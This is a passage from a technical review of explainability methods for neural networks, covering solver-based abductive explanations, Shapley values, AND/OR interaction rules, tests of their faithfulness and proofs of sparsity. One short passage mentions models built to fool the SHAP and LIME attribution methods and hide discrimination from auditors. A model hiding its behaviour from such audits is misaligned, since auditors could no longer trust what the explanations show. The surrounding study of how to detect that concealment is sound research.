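1. Write the network as a set of constraints. The weighted sums are linear equations. A ReLU unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, also needs a yes-or-no variable for which of the two cases applies.
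2. Add the permitted range of each input, and fix every input at its actual value.
3. Free one input, and ask the solver whether any permitted values would now give a different class.
4. If there are none, leave the input free. If there are some, fix it again.
5. Do the same for each of the other inputs. Those that are still fixed at the end form the explanation.

One pass over the inputs is enough because freeing more inputs can only create more ways to change the class, so an input that had to stay fixed early on would also have to stay fixed later. The order in which inputs are freed affects the result. In the loan example, freeing age and purpose first leaves only the credit score or only the bank balance in the explanation, while freeing the credit score and bank balance first leaves {age, purpose}.

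*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses a network small enough to check by hand. Input $x_1$ lies between 0 and 0.7, and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.5. The hidden units compute $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. The first class's score is the sum of the two units, and the second class's score is the first unit minus the second, so the first class wins whenever $x_1$ is greater than $x_2$. At $x_1 = 0.7$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, the first class still wins if $x_2$ is freed, because $x_2$ can't exceed 0.5. If $x_1$ is freed as well, it could be 0.1, and the two classes would tie, so the explanation is $x_1 = 0.7$.

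With $h$ hidden units there are up to $2^h$ combinations of cases. Solvers rule out most of them without trying each one, but the work can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### Guarantees instead of weights

The explanation {credit score} covers applicants of any age with any savings, including many the model was never run on. But it covers only those with a credit score of exactly 750, even though the model would approve an applicant with 749 too. It also has no weights, so applicants can't use it to see how close the decision was.

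One prediction can have many abductive explanations. In the earlier majority vote with eleven voters, any six who are present settle the result, which makes 462 explanations, compared with 1,024 AND rules. "Every permitted value" can also include combinations that never occur, like the earlier 12-year-old with a doctorate, and a single one is enough to force an input into the explanation.

The three-input example shows how the two kinds of rule are related. Suppose that each variable can only be present or masked, and that the class is "score at least 2". The score reaches 2 only when b and c are both present, with or without a. The set {b, c} is therefore the only abductive explanation of the full input, and a is irrelevant. This depends on the threshold. If the class is "score at least 1", both {a} and {b, c} are explanations, and if it is "score at least 3", only {a, b, c} is.

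The score an abductive explanation guarantees can be much lower than the network's actual score. Here {b, c} guarantees a score of 2, while the full input scores 6. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, measured this gap for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. On an email data set with 57 columns, the model's average confidence in one of the two classes was 0.92. The explanations fixed about 13 columns on average and guaranteed a confidence of only 0.52, barely enough to keep the class.

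Chagas and colleagues fix this by freeing an input only if the score is sure to stay above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 75% of the original score, the explanations for the emails grew to about 19 columns and guaranteed a confidence of 0.89. They also found an explanation of the same size with a stronger guarantee for between 1% and 34% of inputs, depending on the data set and the class.

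### Irrelevant inputs with large Shapley values

Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang have used abductive explanations to argue against Shapley values as a measure of importance. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant otherwise. According to *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), if Shapley values measure importance, an irrelevant input should never get a nonzero value or outrank a relevant one, and a relevant input should never get zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables, and warns that people could then look for the causes of a prediction in the wrong place.

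The three-input example appears to support them only because the two explanations concern different outputs. Input a is irrelevant to the class "score at least 2", yet its Shapley value is 2, the same as for b and c. Those Shapley values divide the score among the inputs, and masking a lowers the score from 6 to 2. If the score is replaced with 1 when it is at least 2 and 0 otherwise, both explanations concern the class. The Shapley value of a is then 0, and b and c get 0.5 each, in agreement with the abductive explanation.

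This reply works here because adding a variable never removes the class. It fails for a lender who approves anyone who has no outstanding loan or has both a job and a guarantor. Suppose an applicant has a job, a guarantor and an outstanding loan, and the baseline value for each is "no". The only abductive explanation of the approval is {job, guarantor}, so the loan is irrelevant. With 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, the AND rules are a constant of 1, a weight of −1 for the loan alone, and a weight of +1 for all three together. The Shapley values are 1/3 for the job, 1/3 for the guarantor and −2/3 for the loan. The irrelevant input has the largest absolute value, even though the Shapley values are now computed from the class itself.

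This can also happen without masking, when one averages over "yes" and "no" for each missing input and treats them as equally likely. With this averaging, if the lender also requires a third condition from people with outstanding loans, the loan gets −0.27 and each of the three conditions gets 0.23.

Whether these numbers mislead a reader depends on what the reader wants to know. A ranking that puts the loan first would mislead an applicant asking what secured the approval, since that was the job and the guarantor. But a loan officer asking what counted against the applicant needs to know about the loan, which the abductive explanation leaves out. Shapley's dummy axiom guarantees zero only for a variable that never changes the output, and the loan does change it when the guarantor is missing. The counterexamples are correct, but they refute the Shapley value only for people who already accept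 that importance means belonging to an abductive explanation.

A Shapley value of zero for a relevant input is harder to defend. Suppose a network outputs 1 if two variables are both present or both masked, and 0 otherwise. For the full input, both variables are needed to guarantee the class, yet each has a Shapley value of 0. The AND rules still show that the output depends on both variables, with a constant of 1, a weight of −1 for each variable and a weight of +2 for the pair.

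The objection therefore applies to giving each variable one number, not to the full list of rules. Which sets of variables determine the class when the others are either present or masked can be worked out from the list, but other values require the solver.

### Turning explanations into scores

Someone who wants one number per input can also compute it from the abductive explanations. Biradar and colleagues propose three ways to do so:

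- The *Holler-Packel index* counts the explanations that contain the input.
- The *Deegan-Packel index* gives each explanation one unit to divide equally among its members, just as the Shapley value divides the weight of an AND rule.
- The *Responsibility index* is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the input.

These can rank the same inputs differently. Suppose a model approves anyone with good credit, and anyone with savings who also has a job, a guarantor or a pension. For an applicant with all five, the explanations are {credit}, {savings, job}, {savings, guarantor} and {savings, pension}.

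| Index | Credit | Savings | Job, guarantor or pension (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Responsibility | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Savings come first in two of the rankings because they appear in three explanations, while credit comes first in the third ranking because it is enough by itself.

Biradar and colleagues show that each index is the only one to satisfy its own set of axioms. All three give scores that don't depend on the order in which the inputs are listed, and give zero to an input that appears in no explanation. Each also satisfies a form of monotonicity. For the first two, an input that keeps all its explanations and gains more can't get a lower score. For the Responsibility index, monotonicity depends only on the size of the smallest explanation.

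The remaining axiom fixes the sum of the scores. For the Deegan-Packel index, this sum must equal the number of explanations, which is easy to accept. For the Holler-Packel index, it must equal the number of explanations containing each input, added up over all inputs. The index itself produces that total, so the axiom is persuasive mainly to people who already want to count explanations.

In the earlier lender example, all three indices are zero for the outstanding loan, as Marques-Silva and Huang would want. The indices also can't show that the loan counted against the applicant, because they are never negative.

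The indices have their clearest advantage against deceptive models. Biradar and colleagues report that they reveal biases in models built to fool SHAP and LIME, another attribution method that samples inputs near the one being explained. Masking can miss the discrimination in the deceptive lender's network described earlier, but a proof over all permitted inputs also covers the real applicants. However, computing the indices requires every abductive explanation of the input, and finding even one takes a series of solver calls.

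### How large a network a solver can handle

A solver needs every weight inside the network, whereas the methods for weighted rules need only the network's outputs. The solver's running time also rises steeply with depth. Queiroz and colleagues explained networks with 16 neurons in each hidden layer. On heart-disease records with 13 columns, computing the same number of explanations took about 10 seconds with two hidden layers and 55 minutes with four.

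Their remedy, domain slicing, cuts the range of an input in half and treats each half separately. Within one half, some hidden units are always on or always off, so the solver no longer has to consider both cases for them.

Gomes and colleagues first try to avoid the solver by passing the permitted ranges through the network layer by layer with simple interval arithmetic. In their two-input network, freeing $x_2$ gives a range of 1.1 to 1.7 for the first class and 0.4 to 1.0 for the second. The ranges don't overlap, so the class can't change. Ranges computed this way are often too wide, so an overlap doesn't prove that the class can change. When the ranges overlap, the researchers call the solver and use the ranges to simplify its constraints.

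Both methods produce the same explanations as the original one. The table gives total times in seconds, with three sliced inputs for domain slicing.

| Method | Data (inputs) | Network | Original time | New time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slicing | Heart disease (13) | 4 hidden layers of 16 | 3,318 | 1,974 |
| Slicing | Australian credit (14) | 4 hidden layers of 16 | 6,156 | 3,867 |
| Slicing | Cars (25) | 4 hidden layers of 16 | 387 | 460 |
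| Intervals | Small digit images (64) | 6 layers of 12 | 3,505 | 376 |
| Intervals | MNIST digits (784) | 6 layers of 8 | 9,171 | 2,513 |
| Intervals | MNIST digits (784) | 4 layers of 8 | 1,456 | 2,444 |

The interval method took about two seconds per explanation for the small digits and two minutes for the larger MNIST network. It was slower than the original on many of the smaller networks, where the original needed little solving. On the larger MNIST network, solver time fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13 seconds, so nearly all of the remaining 42 minutes went to other work, such as computing the ranges.

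*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) handles larger networks by weakening the guarantee. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, each free pixel may change by at most 0.05 in images of digits and 0.01 in images of traffic signs. The explanation guarantees that the class stays the same if the free pixels get slightly lighter or darker, but not if they turn from black to white.

FAME also frees many pixels at once. Two pixels that don't change the class individually can change it together, so testing each pixel separately isn't enough. FAME computes an upper limit on how much each pixel could reduce the predicted class's lead, and frees a group only if its limits add up to less than the lead. It then recalculates the limits and looks for more pixels to free. Afterwards, an exact tool called VERIX+ can remove any unnecessary pixels left in the explanation.

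| Network | VERIX+ alone | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

Boumazouza and colleagues describe their explanations as consistently smaller, but the third row is an exception. These networks are still tiny, and the fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten neurons. An explanation that lists 224 of an image's 784 pixels is long for such a simple network.

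They also tried a small residual network, ResNet-2B, on photographs of 1,024 pixels, where the exact tool ran out of time or memory. FAME's main search took about 32 minutes per image and freed 476 pixels on average. They report an average of only 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure. The later steps can only free more pixels, so the two averages presumably cover different images.

*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) explains the deepest networks in this section, which are fully connected with up to 14 layers and 50 neurons in each hidden layer. An explanation can be any formula that guarantees the class, rather than a minimal set of fixed inputs. The main idea is to hold hidden units in the on or off state they have for the input being explained, and to add the conditions for those states to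 the explanation.

Their small example has three inputs between 0 and 4, and two hidden units that compute $\max(0, 2x_1 + x_3)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$. The first unit counts towards the first class, and the second counts four times as strongly towards the other class. At $(1, 1, 3)$, the first unit is on and the second is off. Whenever the units are in these states, the network predicts the first class, so the explanation is $2x_1 + x_3 > 0$ and $x_2 \leq x_1 + x_3$. The ordinary abductive explanations for the same point are the three pairs of inputs, with each input fixed at its value there. The formula covers every case those pairs cover and also shows how the inputs can offset one another, which a list of fixed inputs cannot do.

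Holding a unit in one state also means the solver doesn't have to consider both states. With limits of 5 to 15 minutes per explanation, the earlier approach, which doesn't hold units, never finished on networks deeper than four layers. Holding every unit worked well for traffic signs and medical tables, but the solver ran out of time on deeper networks for digits and photographs. On those networks, it helped to free the units whose state differed between the input and a slightly altered copy that was classified differently.

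Each resulting formula can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for an explanation from VERIX, the predecessor of VERIX+. Kolárik and colleagues point out that a program can still extract useful facts from such a formula within seconds, such as how far one can darken each pixel of a digit without changing its class. People then read the program's summary instead of the formula.

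## Testing whether the rules match the network

A solver can prove what an abductive explanation guarantees. The weighted rules are instead guaranteed to add up to the network's score on each masked input. In 2021, Ren and colleagues went further and claimed that these rules reflect the logic the network itself uses. They called this property objectiveness, defined it in two ways, and ran the first experiments on it.

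### Two definitions of objectiveness

Let $v(x)$ be the network's score on an input $x$, and $g(x)$ the score that the explanation predicts. The first definition requires $g(x) = v(x)$ for every $x$, including inputs unlike any in the training data. The second definition, universal matching, covers one input and its masked versions. It requires $g(S) = v(S)$ for every subset $S$ of that input's variables.

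Masked inputs are also inputs, so an explanation that meets the first definition meets the second. The reverse isn't true, because a list of rules for one sentence doesn't predict the network's score on another. Someone could compute a new list that adds up to the right score for each sentence, but only by running the network on that sentence first.

Ren and colleagues motivated these definitions with a distillation experiment. They took a VGG-11, an 11-layer image network, trained to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10, and trained a second VGG-11 to reproduce its logits. They compared the two with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to make a heat map of the image regions that support a class. The second network's outputs were similar to the first's, but its heat maps were significantly different. Ren and colleagues concluded that a distilled model can copy a network's outputs without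 copying its logic.

That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment applies a stricter standard than either definition. Both definitions concern only outputs, whereas a heat map depends on what happens inside the network. Suppose one network detects a cat's ears and tail in separate places and adds up the evidence at the end, while another combines the two in one place several layers earlier. They could give the same score on every possible image and still have different heat maps. A list of AND rules has no layers, so it can't be held to this standard. The experiment also needs a baseline, because two networks trained on the same labels from different random starting weights may have different heat maps too.

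### Zero error by construction

The 2021 paper also measures how far each explanation is from meeting the second definition. The measure is the average absolute difference between $v(S)$ and $g(S)$ over all masked inputs, divided by the absolute score of the full input. These are the results for a five-layer network on three tables of data, where the third task is to predict bicycle rentals:

| Explanation | TV news | Census | Bicycles |
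|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled boosted trees | 0.77 | 9.35 | 1.51 |
| Distilled soft decision tree | 1.16 | 25.95 | – |
| Distilled network | 0.67 | 12.76 | 1.40 |
| Shapley values | 0.79 | 11.02 | 1.79 |
| All AND rules | 0.0000004 | 0.000004 | 0.000001 |

The AND rules have the lowest error by a factor of more than a million, but this was guaranteed. As shown earlier, the full list can match any $2^n$ outputs, even random numbers, so its error would be zero whatever the network had learned. The tiny errors in the last row are what one would expect from rounding.

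The other rows are a little more informative. The distilled models had learned from ordinary inputs, so the test measures how well they extrapolate to masked ones. Training them on masked inputs would make the comparison fairer, since computing the AND rules uses the network's output on every masked input.

In the 2023 version, Ren and colleagues replaced this measure with one they called unfaithfulness. It is the average squared error over all masked inputs:

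$$\rho = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S \subseteq N} \Bigl( v(S) - \sum_{L \subseteq S} w(L) \Bigr)^2,$$

where $w(L)$ is whatever number the explanation gives to the set $L$. The next table adds a text network and a network that looks for eyeglasses in photographs of faces. The columns have different scales and can't be compared with one another.

| Explanation | TV news | Census | Film reviews | Faces |
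|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 125.5 | 55.6 | 15.8 | 1.57 |
| Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | 182.0 | 34.7 | 4.05 | 0.42 |
| Shapley-Taylor, up to triples | 177.7 | 41.0 | 2.50 | 0.045 |
| All AND rules | nearly 0 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |

The result in the last row is again determined in advance. The high errors for Shapley values partly reflect their purpose. In the three-input example, they predict 2 for each variable present, which gives an unfaithfulness of 3.88. The best possible prediction from a constant and one number per variable has an error of 1.19. More than two thirds of the Shapley error therefore comes from the fact that Shapley values divide up the score of the full input and are not fitted to the other seven scores. Faith-Shap, which is fitted to them, has an error of 0.19 with a cap of 2, but the comparison doesn't include it.

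The 2023 version also made the test harder for Shapley values. In 2021, the prediction for a masked input was the score with everything masked plus the Shapley values of the variables present. The 2023 formula leaves out the score with everything masked. Suppose a network scores 10 with everything masked and each variable adds 2. The Shapley values describe this network perfectly, but under the 2023 formula every prediction is 10 too low, so their unfaithfulness is 100.

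Only the Shapley-Taylor rows of the table provide evidence about the networks, because only those results could have come out differently. For faces, raising the cap from pairs to triples cuts the error by nine tenths, which suggests that larger combinations matter little to that network. For the census network, the same change raises the error from 34.7 to 41.0. Adding terms to a best fit can never increase its error, so some of this error must come from the way Shapley-Taylor redistributes the weights of larger rules.

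### Functions and networks with known answers

A more demanding test starts from rules known in advance. Ren and colleagues generated 100 functions that are sums of products, such as $x_1x_3 + x_3x_4x_5 + x_4x_6$, where each variable is 0 or 1. They gave each function 10 variables and 10 to 100 terms, and tried 200 random inputs on it. If an input had $m$ true rules, they took the $m$ strongest rules from the explanation and divided the number of rules on both lists by the number on at least one. Finding nine out of ten true rules gives an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82.

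They did the same for 100 functions that also contain sigmoids, which map any number to a value between 0 and 1, and then for trained networks.

| What they explained | AND rules | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor, pairs | Shapley-Taylor, triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of products | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Functions with sigmoids | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Five-layer network | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
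| The same with skip connections | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

The perfect score on sums of products was inevitable. The product $x_3x_4x_5$ equals 1 only if all three variables are 1, so with a baseline of 0 it is already an AND rule with weight 1. Because only one list of AND rules matches every output, the formula has to return the terms of the function. The researchers also gave the terms different coefficients and recovered those exactly, and both results confirm that the program works.

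The sigmoid functions allow slightly more error. One of them contains the term $\text{sigmoid}(5x_4x_5 - 5x_6 - 2.5)$, which exceeds 0.5 only when $x_4$ and $x_5$ are 1 and $x_6$ is 0. The answer key lists this as one rule on all three variables. If masking switches each variable to its other value, the exact list has a weight of 0.77 for all three, but also about 0.08 for $x_6$ alone and about 0.08 for the pair $\{x_4, x_5\}$. The overlap is unaffected because the weak rules rank below the strong one.

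Some of the competing methods also score low because of how they are defined. An index limited to pairs can't detect a rule on three variables. The Shapley interaction index has no such limit, but it gives small sets a share of the effects of larger rules that contain them. In the three-input example, its two largest values are for {b, c} and {a, b, c}, which are both true rules. The inputs a, b and c tie for third, and only a is a true rule.

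The researchers wrote ten functions out of ANDs and ORs, including one that returns 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both positive, or $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are all positive, or $x_3$ and $x_5$ are both positive. For each function, they labelled 100,000 inputs of random noise and trained networks to predict the labels. They counted a true rule as present in an input if all its variables exceeded 0.5. The networks were not guaranteed to learn these rules, so an overlap of 0.97 or 0.98 is evidence that the AND weights can recover something a network has learned.

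However, the task is easier than it may seem. If the noise follows a standard normal distribution, about 80% of inputs contain none of the three rules in that example. About 89% of the rest contain exactly one, so for these inputs the explanation only has to rank the right rule first.

Inputs with several true rules are harder, because the function joins its conditions with "or". When all three conditions hold, its exact AND list has seven equally strong rules, as the earlier list for "funny", "witty" and "charming" did. Ranking them by strength therefore doesn't separate the three in the answer key from the other four. A network's log odds may be easier to explain than the function itself, because they can keep rising when a second condition is met, even though the label can't change.

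### Why a shortfall may be the network's

Ren and colleagues attribute the few hundredths missing from a perfect score to the networks, since training may not produce exactly the rules that generated the labels. If a network gets nearly all of its labels right by relying on a different combination of variables, a correct explanation would include that combination and score lower as a result.

The answer key can also be wrong. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ are large and $x_4$ is 0.1, the second condition holds and contributes to the label, but the key omits it because 0.1 is below 0.5. An explanation that correctly included the rule could then get a lower score.

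The first version of the paper included a harder test, in which the researchers relabelled the real records in the TV news data using ten AND-OR functions. The overlap fell to about 0.82. Columns in real data are often correlated, so a network can use one in place of another and still predict the label. It can't do this with columns of independent noise, which may explain why the overlap was higher for those. But masking one of two correlated columns creates unrealistic inputs, and the network's odd behaviour on those inputs could also explain the lower overlap. The 2023 version leaves out this data set.

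When a known-answer test uses a formula, the true rules are certain, but the method cannot fail because algebra guarantees that it will find them. When the test uses a trained network, a rule may be missing because the method failed to find it or because the network never learned it. One way to check is to apply the labelling function to the same masked inputs as the network. If their outputs agree in most cases, the network has probably learned the function, and any missing rules are due to the method or the answer key. If they disagree, the network has learned something else.

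Formulas with known rules would be a better test of the newer lists that mix AND and OR rules. Many such lists match every output, and the optimisation can settle on the wrong one, so finding the right rules would be an achievement.

### How well a short list does

Li and Zhang proposed requirements that a network could fail to meet, in response to the worry that the weights are only a mathematical transformation. One is that a few rules should account for the network's output. The accuracy of these few rules is informative because, unlike the full list, a short list can be wrong. The other requirements concern whether rules recur across inputs and networks and push towards the same class.

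The explained-effect ratio that Ren and colleagues used for their And-Or graphs is a poor measure of this accuracy because it covers only the full input, where dropped rules can cancel out. If someone keeps two rules of weight +3 and drops ten rules of weight +1 and ten of weight −1, the ratio is 100%. Ren and colleagues also defined an alternative that divides by the total absolute weight of all the rules, kept or dropped, which gives 6/26, or 23%, in this example.

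Retained rules of opposite sign can also inflate the ratio. If the network's score is 6 and the two retained rules have weights of +10 and −9, the list predicts a score of 1. The ratio is still $19/(19+5)$, or 79%, because the retained weights are large compared with the error. In the earlier example of an acceptable sentence, the ratio of 99.12% means that the error on the full input is about 0.9% of the total absolute weight retained, but the error can be a much larger share of the score.

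The 2026 test by Zhang and colleagues avoids these problems by checking every masked input. Its measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \sum_{x'} \bigl(v(x') - h(x')\bigr)^2}{\sum_x \sum_{x'} \bigl(v(x') - \bar{v}(x)\bigr)^2},$$

where $x$ runs over the inputs, $x'$ runs over the masked versions of each, $h$ is the prediction of the short list, and $\bar{v}(x)$ is the network's average score over the masked versions of $x$. The earlier figure of 99.7% for lists of 100 rules is an $R^2$ of 0.997, give or take 0.002 across image networks, language models and a network for three-dimensional shapes. This is the strongest of the results on matching, because errors of opposite sign can't cancel out and 100 weights can't match just any 1,024 outputs.

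Even so, inputs whose scores vary widely dominate the measure. Suppose the scores for one sentence have a variance of 400 and those for another have a variance of 1. A list that predicts the first sentence's scores perfectly, but does no better on the second than predicting its average score every time, gives an $R^2$ of about 0.998.

Like any average over all masked inputs, $R^2$ is also a poor guide to the error on the full input and those closest to it. Only 11 of the 1,024 masked inputs keep at least nine of the ten variables, so $R^2$ could be 0.997 even with an error of about half a standard deviation on each of them, if the list were exact everywhere else. The full input is especially prone to error because it triggers every dropped rule, whether AND or OR. Reporting the error separately for each number of masked variables would show whether it is larger on these inputs in practice.

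### Random functions and untrained networks

Judging a figure of 0.997 also requires knowing how well a short list can fit functions that have no interesting rules, and random functions are the simplest control. If the 1,024 scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the best 100 Fourier coefficients would explain only about 43% of their variance. With AND and OR rules, there are about twice as many terms to choose from, so the fit could be somewhat better, but it would still be far below 99.7%. The scores of trained networks are therefore much more regular than random numbers. Shuffling a network's real scores among the masked inputs would be a similar control that keeps the same set of scores.

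Any function that changes gradually as words appear would easily beat random numbers, though. A harder control is a simple model with a similar number of weights. Ten variables have 45 pairs, so a regression with a constant, single variables and pairs needs 56 numbers. If this regression also reached 0.99, it would mainly show that scores are nearly a sum of the effects of single variables and pairs, and the 100 AND and OR rules would add little. This is plausible, since one number per word explained 84% of the variance for short film reviews in the SPEX tests.

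Testing untrained networks would show whether short lists result from learning. The nearest existing evidence is in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, for which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) extracted rules before and during training. They found that networks with random initial weights had mostly medium-order rules and few of very low or very high order. Early in training, the medium- and high-order rules faded and the low-order rules grew stronger.

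Noise would produce the initial pattern. If every output has an independent error, the typical size of an AND weight of order $k$ is proportional to $2^{k/2}$, and ten variables have $\binom{10}{k}$ such weights. The product of the two, which gives the total for each order, peaks at order 6, where it is about 50 times as large as at order 10 and more than 100 times as large as at order 1.

This answers part of the worry about mathematical transformations. An exact list can be computed as easily for an untrained network as for a trained one, but the two lists differ, so the rules' weights depend on what the network has learned. A direct control would also compare the $R^2$ of 100 rules before and after training. If an untrained network also reached 0.99, accurate short lists would result from the architecture or the masking rather than indicate learned concepts.

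### Natural edits

All of these tests use masked sentences, but people who read an explanation usually care about real ones. Ren and colleagues give two examples of real changes to a sentence, both from a network that judges film reviews.

In the first, they changed "it's just not very smart" to "it's not just very smart". The weight of the rule on "just", "not", "very" and "smart" went from −0.715 to 3.563. The weights show that the network responds to word order, but nobody could have predicted the second weight from the first list.

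In the second example, they changed "it's" to "he is", and the weights of {not, smart} and {not, very} stayed at exactly −13.481 and −12.826. They take this as a sign that the network uses common patterns in different sentences, but the weights had to be identical because computing them involves masking every word except "not", "very" and "smart", which are in the same positions in both sentences. The masked inputs are therefore the same, and so are the network's outputs.

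A better test would delete a word and leave a natural sentence, as when removing "very" gives "it's just not smart". The list predicts that masking "very" changes the score by the total weight of the rules it switches off. One could compare that prediction with the change in score when the word is actually deleted. Doing this for many words and sentences would show how far the rules apply to ordinary text, and would also test whether the baseline value is a good substitute for a missing word.

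### Evidence from outside the group

Quanshi Zhang co-wrote all the papers whose tests appear in this section. Two of the papers passed peer review at major conferences, CVPR and ICML, but reviewers check a paper's reasoning and don't usually repeat its experiments.

Work on faster algorithms provides the closest independent evidence. *Learning to Understand*, from a different group, reached a nearly perfect match with a few thousand AND weights, without the added OR rules or the optimisation. This supports the claim that short lists can be accurate. The SPEX results for long texts are weaker evidence, because the match was less close and the lists contain Fourier coefficients instead of AND and OR rules.

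## When a few rules are enough

A list of 100 rules can predict a network's masked outputs only if the many other possible rules have little effect. Researchers have counted the rules that do have a noticeable effect, and the Shanghai group has twice tried to prove that their number must be small.

### Counting the salient rules

The broadest count comes from the group's 2026 study of image, language and 3D-shape networks. The researchers extracted AND and OR rules for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 sentences on subjects such as trade and public health, and 100 motorbike shapes. The networks averaged between 10.2 and 79.1 salient rules per input. Ten variables allow 1,023 AND rules and 1,023 OR rules, excluding the empty set, so between 0.5% and 4% of the candidates were salient.

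The lower figure is about what a network would have if it added up ten separate effects, one per variable. The higher figure is about eight rules per variable, which is a lot for a person to read. These averages also depend on the threshold for counting a rule as salient, which was an absolute weight above 2% of the mean range over many inputs. An input on which the score barely changes may have no rules above that threshold, which lowers the average even if its rules are complicated.

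Other counts are similar. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* reports about 50 salient rules per input across several networks and tasks. In their study of fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues give 50 to 150 as the usual range.

The choice of threshold matters less if the weights shrink quickly. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) sorted the AND weights of networks for tables, images and 3D shapes by size, and found that most of the weights below their threshold declined roughly exponentially. If the weights halve every ten rules, for example, 44 rules exceed 5% of the largest weight and 67 exceed 1%, so a threshold five times lower adds only 23 rules. But a steady decline leaves no gap between the salient rules and the rest. It also fits poorly with the researchers' suggestion that most of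 the weak rules have a weight of exactly zero.

### From average scores to weights

The same paper contains the group's first proof of sparsity, which the machine-learning conference ICLR published in 2024. (Its first author is Qihan Ren, not the Jie Ren of the 2021 paper.) The proof concerns AND rules and works with averages. Let $\bar u^{(m)}$ be the average of $v(S) - v(\emptyset)$ over all masked inputs that keep exactly $m$ of the $n$ variables. The theorem makes three assumptions:

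- *No rules of high order.* Every rule with more than $M$ variables has weight zero, where $M$ is less than $n$. Ren and colleagues argue that a rule on 100 variables would be an overfitted pattern, because masking any one of the 100 would switch it off.
- *A rising average.* If $m' \leq m$, then $\bar u^{(m')} \leq \bar u^{(m)}$. The network becomes more confident, on average, as more of the input appears.
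- *A bounded drop.* If $m' \leq m$, then $\bar u^{(m')} \geq (m'/m)^p\, \bar u^{(m)}$ for some positive constant $p$. With $p = 1$, keeping half of the variables must preserve at least half of the average score, and with $p = 2$ at least a quarter.

None of these assumptions is about the network's architecture. Ren and colleagues therefore attribute sparsity to the task, and argue that a network that must handle partly hidden inputs will end up with few rules.

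The proof adds up the weights of all the rules of order $k$ to get a total, $A^{(k)}$. If someone keeps $m$ variables at random, all $k$ members of a given rule are among them with probability $q_k(m) = \binom{m}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, which is zero if $k > m$. Each total therefore counts towards the average score in proportion to this probability:

$$\bar u^{(m)} = q_1(m)\,A^{(1)} + q_2(m)\,A^{(2)} + \dots + q_M(m)\,A^{(M)}.$$ In the three-input example, the totals for orders 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2 and 3. With two variables kept, the formula gives $\frac{2}{3}\cdot 1 + \frac{1}{3}\cdot 2 = \frac{4}{3}$, which is indeed the average of the scores 1, 1 and 2.

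The assumptions about the average bound the left-hand side. Setting $m' = 1$ in the bounded drop gives $\bar u^{(m)} \leq m^p\, \bar u^{(1)}$, and the rising average makes every $\bar u^{(m)}$ at least zero. The averages for $m$ from $n-M$ to $n$ determine all $M$ totals, so bounds on the averages also bound the totals. Ren and colleagues conclude that each total grows roughly as $n^{p+\delta}\, \bar u^{(1)}$, where the correction $\delta$ allows for totals at different orders that offset each other in the averages.

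A small total doesn't yet mean few rules, because 50 rules of weight +1 and 50 of weight −1 have a total of zero. Ren and colleagues measure this cancellation with

$$\eta^{(k)} = \frac{\sum_{|S|=k} I(S)}{\sum_{|S|=k} |I(S)|},$$

which is 1 or −1 if all the weights of order $k$ have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely. Let $R^{(k)}$ be the number of rules of order $k$ whose absolute weight is at least $\tau$. Then

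$$R^{(k)} \leq \frac{|A^{(k)}|}{\tau\, |\eta^{(k)}|}.$$

If $p$ and $\delta$ are small and the signs don't nearly cancel, the number of salient rules of each order grows as a low power of $n$, while the number of possible rules of all orders doubles with each added variable.

But the last inequality holds for any function. By the definition of $\eta^{(k)}$, dividing $|A^{(k)}|$ by $|\eta^{(k)}|$ gives the total absolute weight of the rules of order $k$, and the number of these rules with absolute weight at least $\tau$ can never exceed that total divided by $\tau$. The assumptions lead to sparsity only if they keep the total small, and they don't limit how much the weights cancel.

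The proof also doesn't cover OR rules. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the proof extends to them, because swapping masked and unmasked inputs turns OR rules into AND rules. The swap is valid, but the proof's assumptions would also have to hold for the swapped problem. A network that can be described with a few AND rules may need many OR rules. For example, if its only AND rule involves nine words, describing it with OR rules alone takes 511 of them.

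### The check on three language models

Ren and colleagues tested their assumptions on the language models OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, using the openings of 1,000 paragraphs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They used the log odds of the next word as the score. They masked only ten meaningful words in each text, so there were 1,024 possible AND rules. A rule was salient if its absolute weight was at least 5% of the largest.

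| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs with a rising average | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Salient rules on those inputs | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Salient rules on other inputs | 43 | 80 | 66 |
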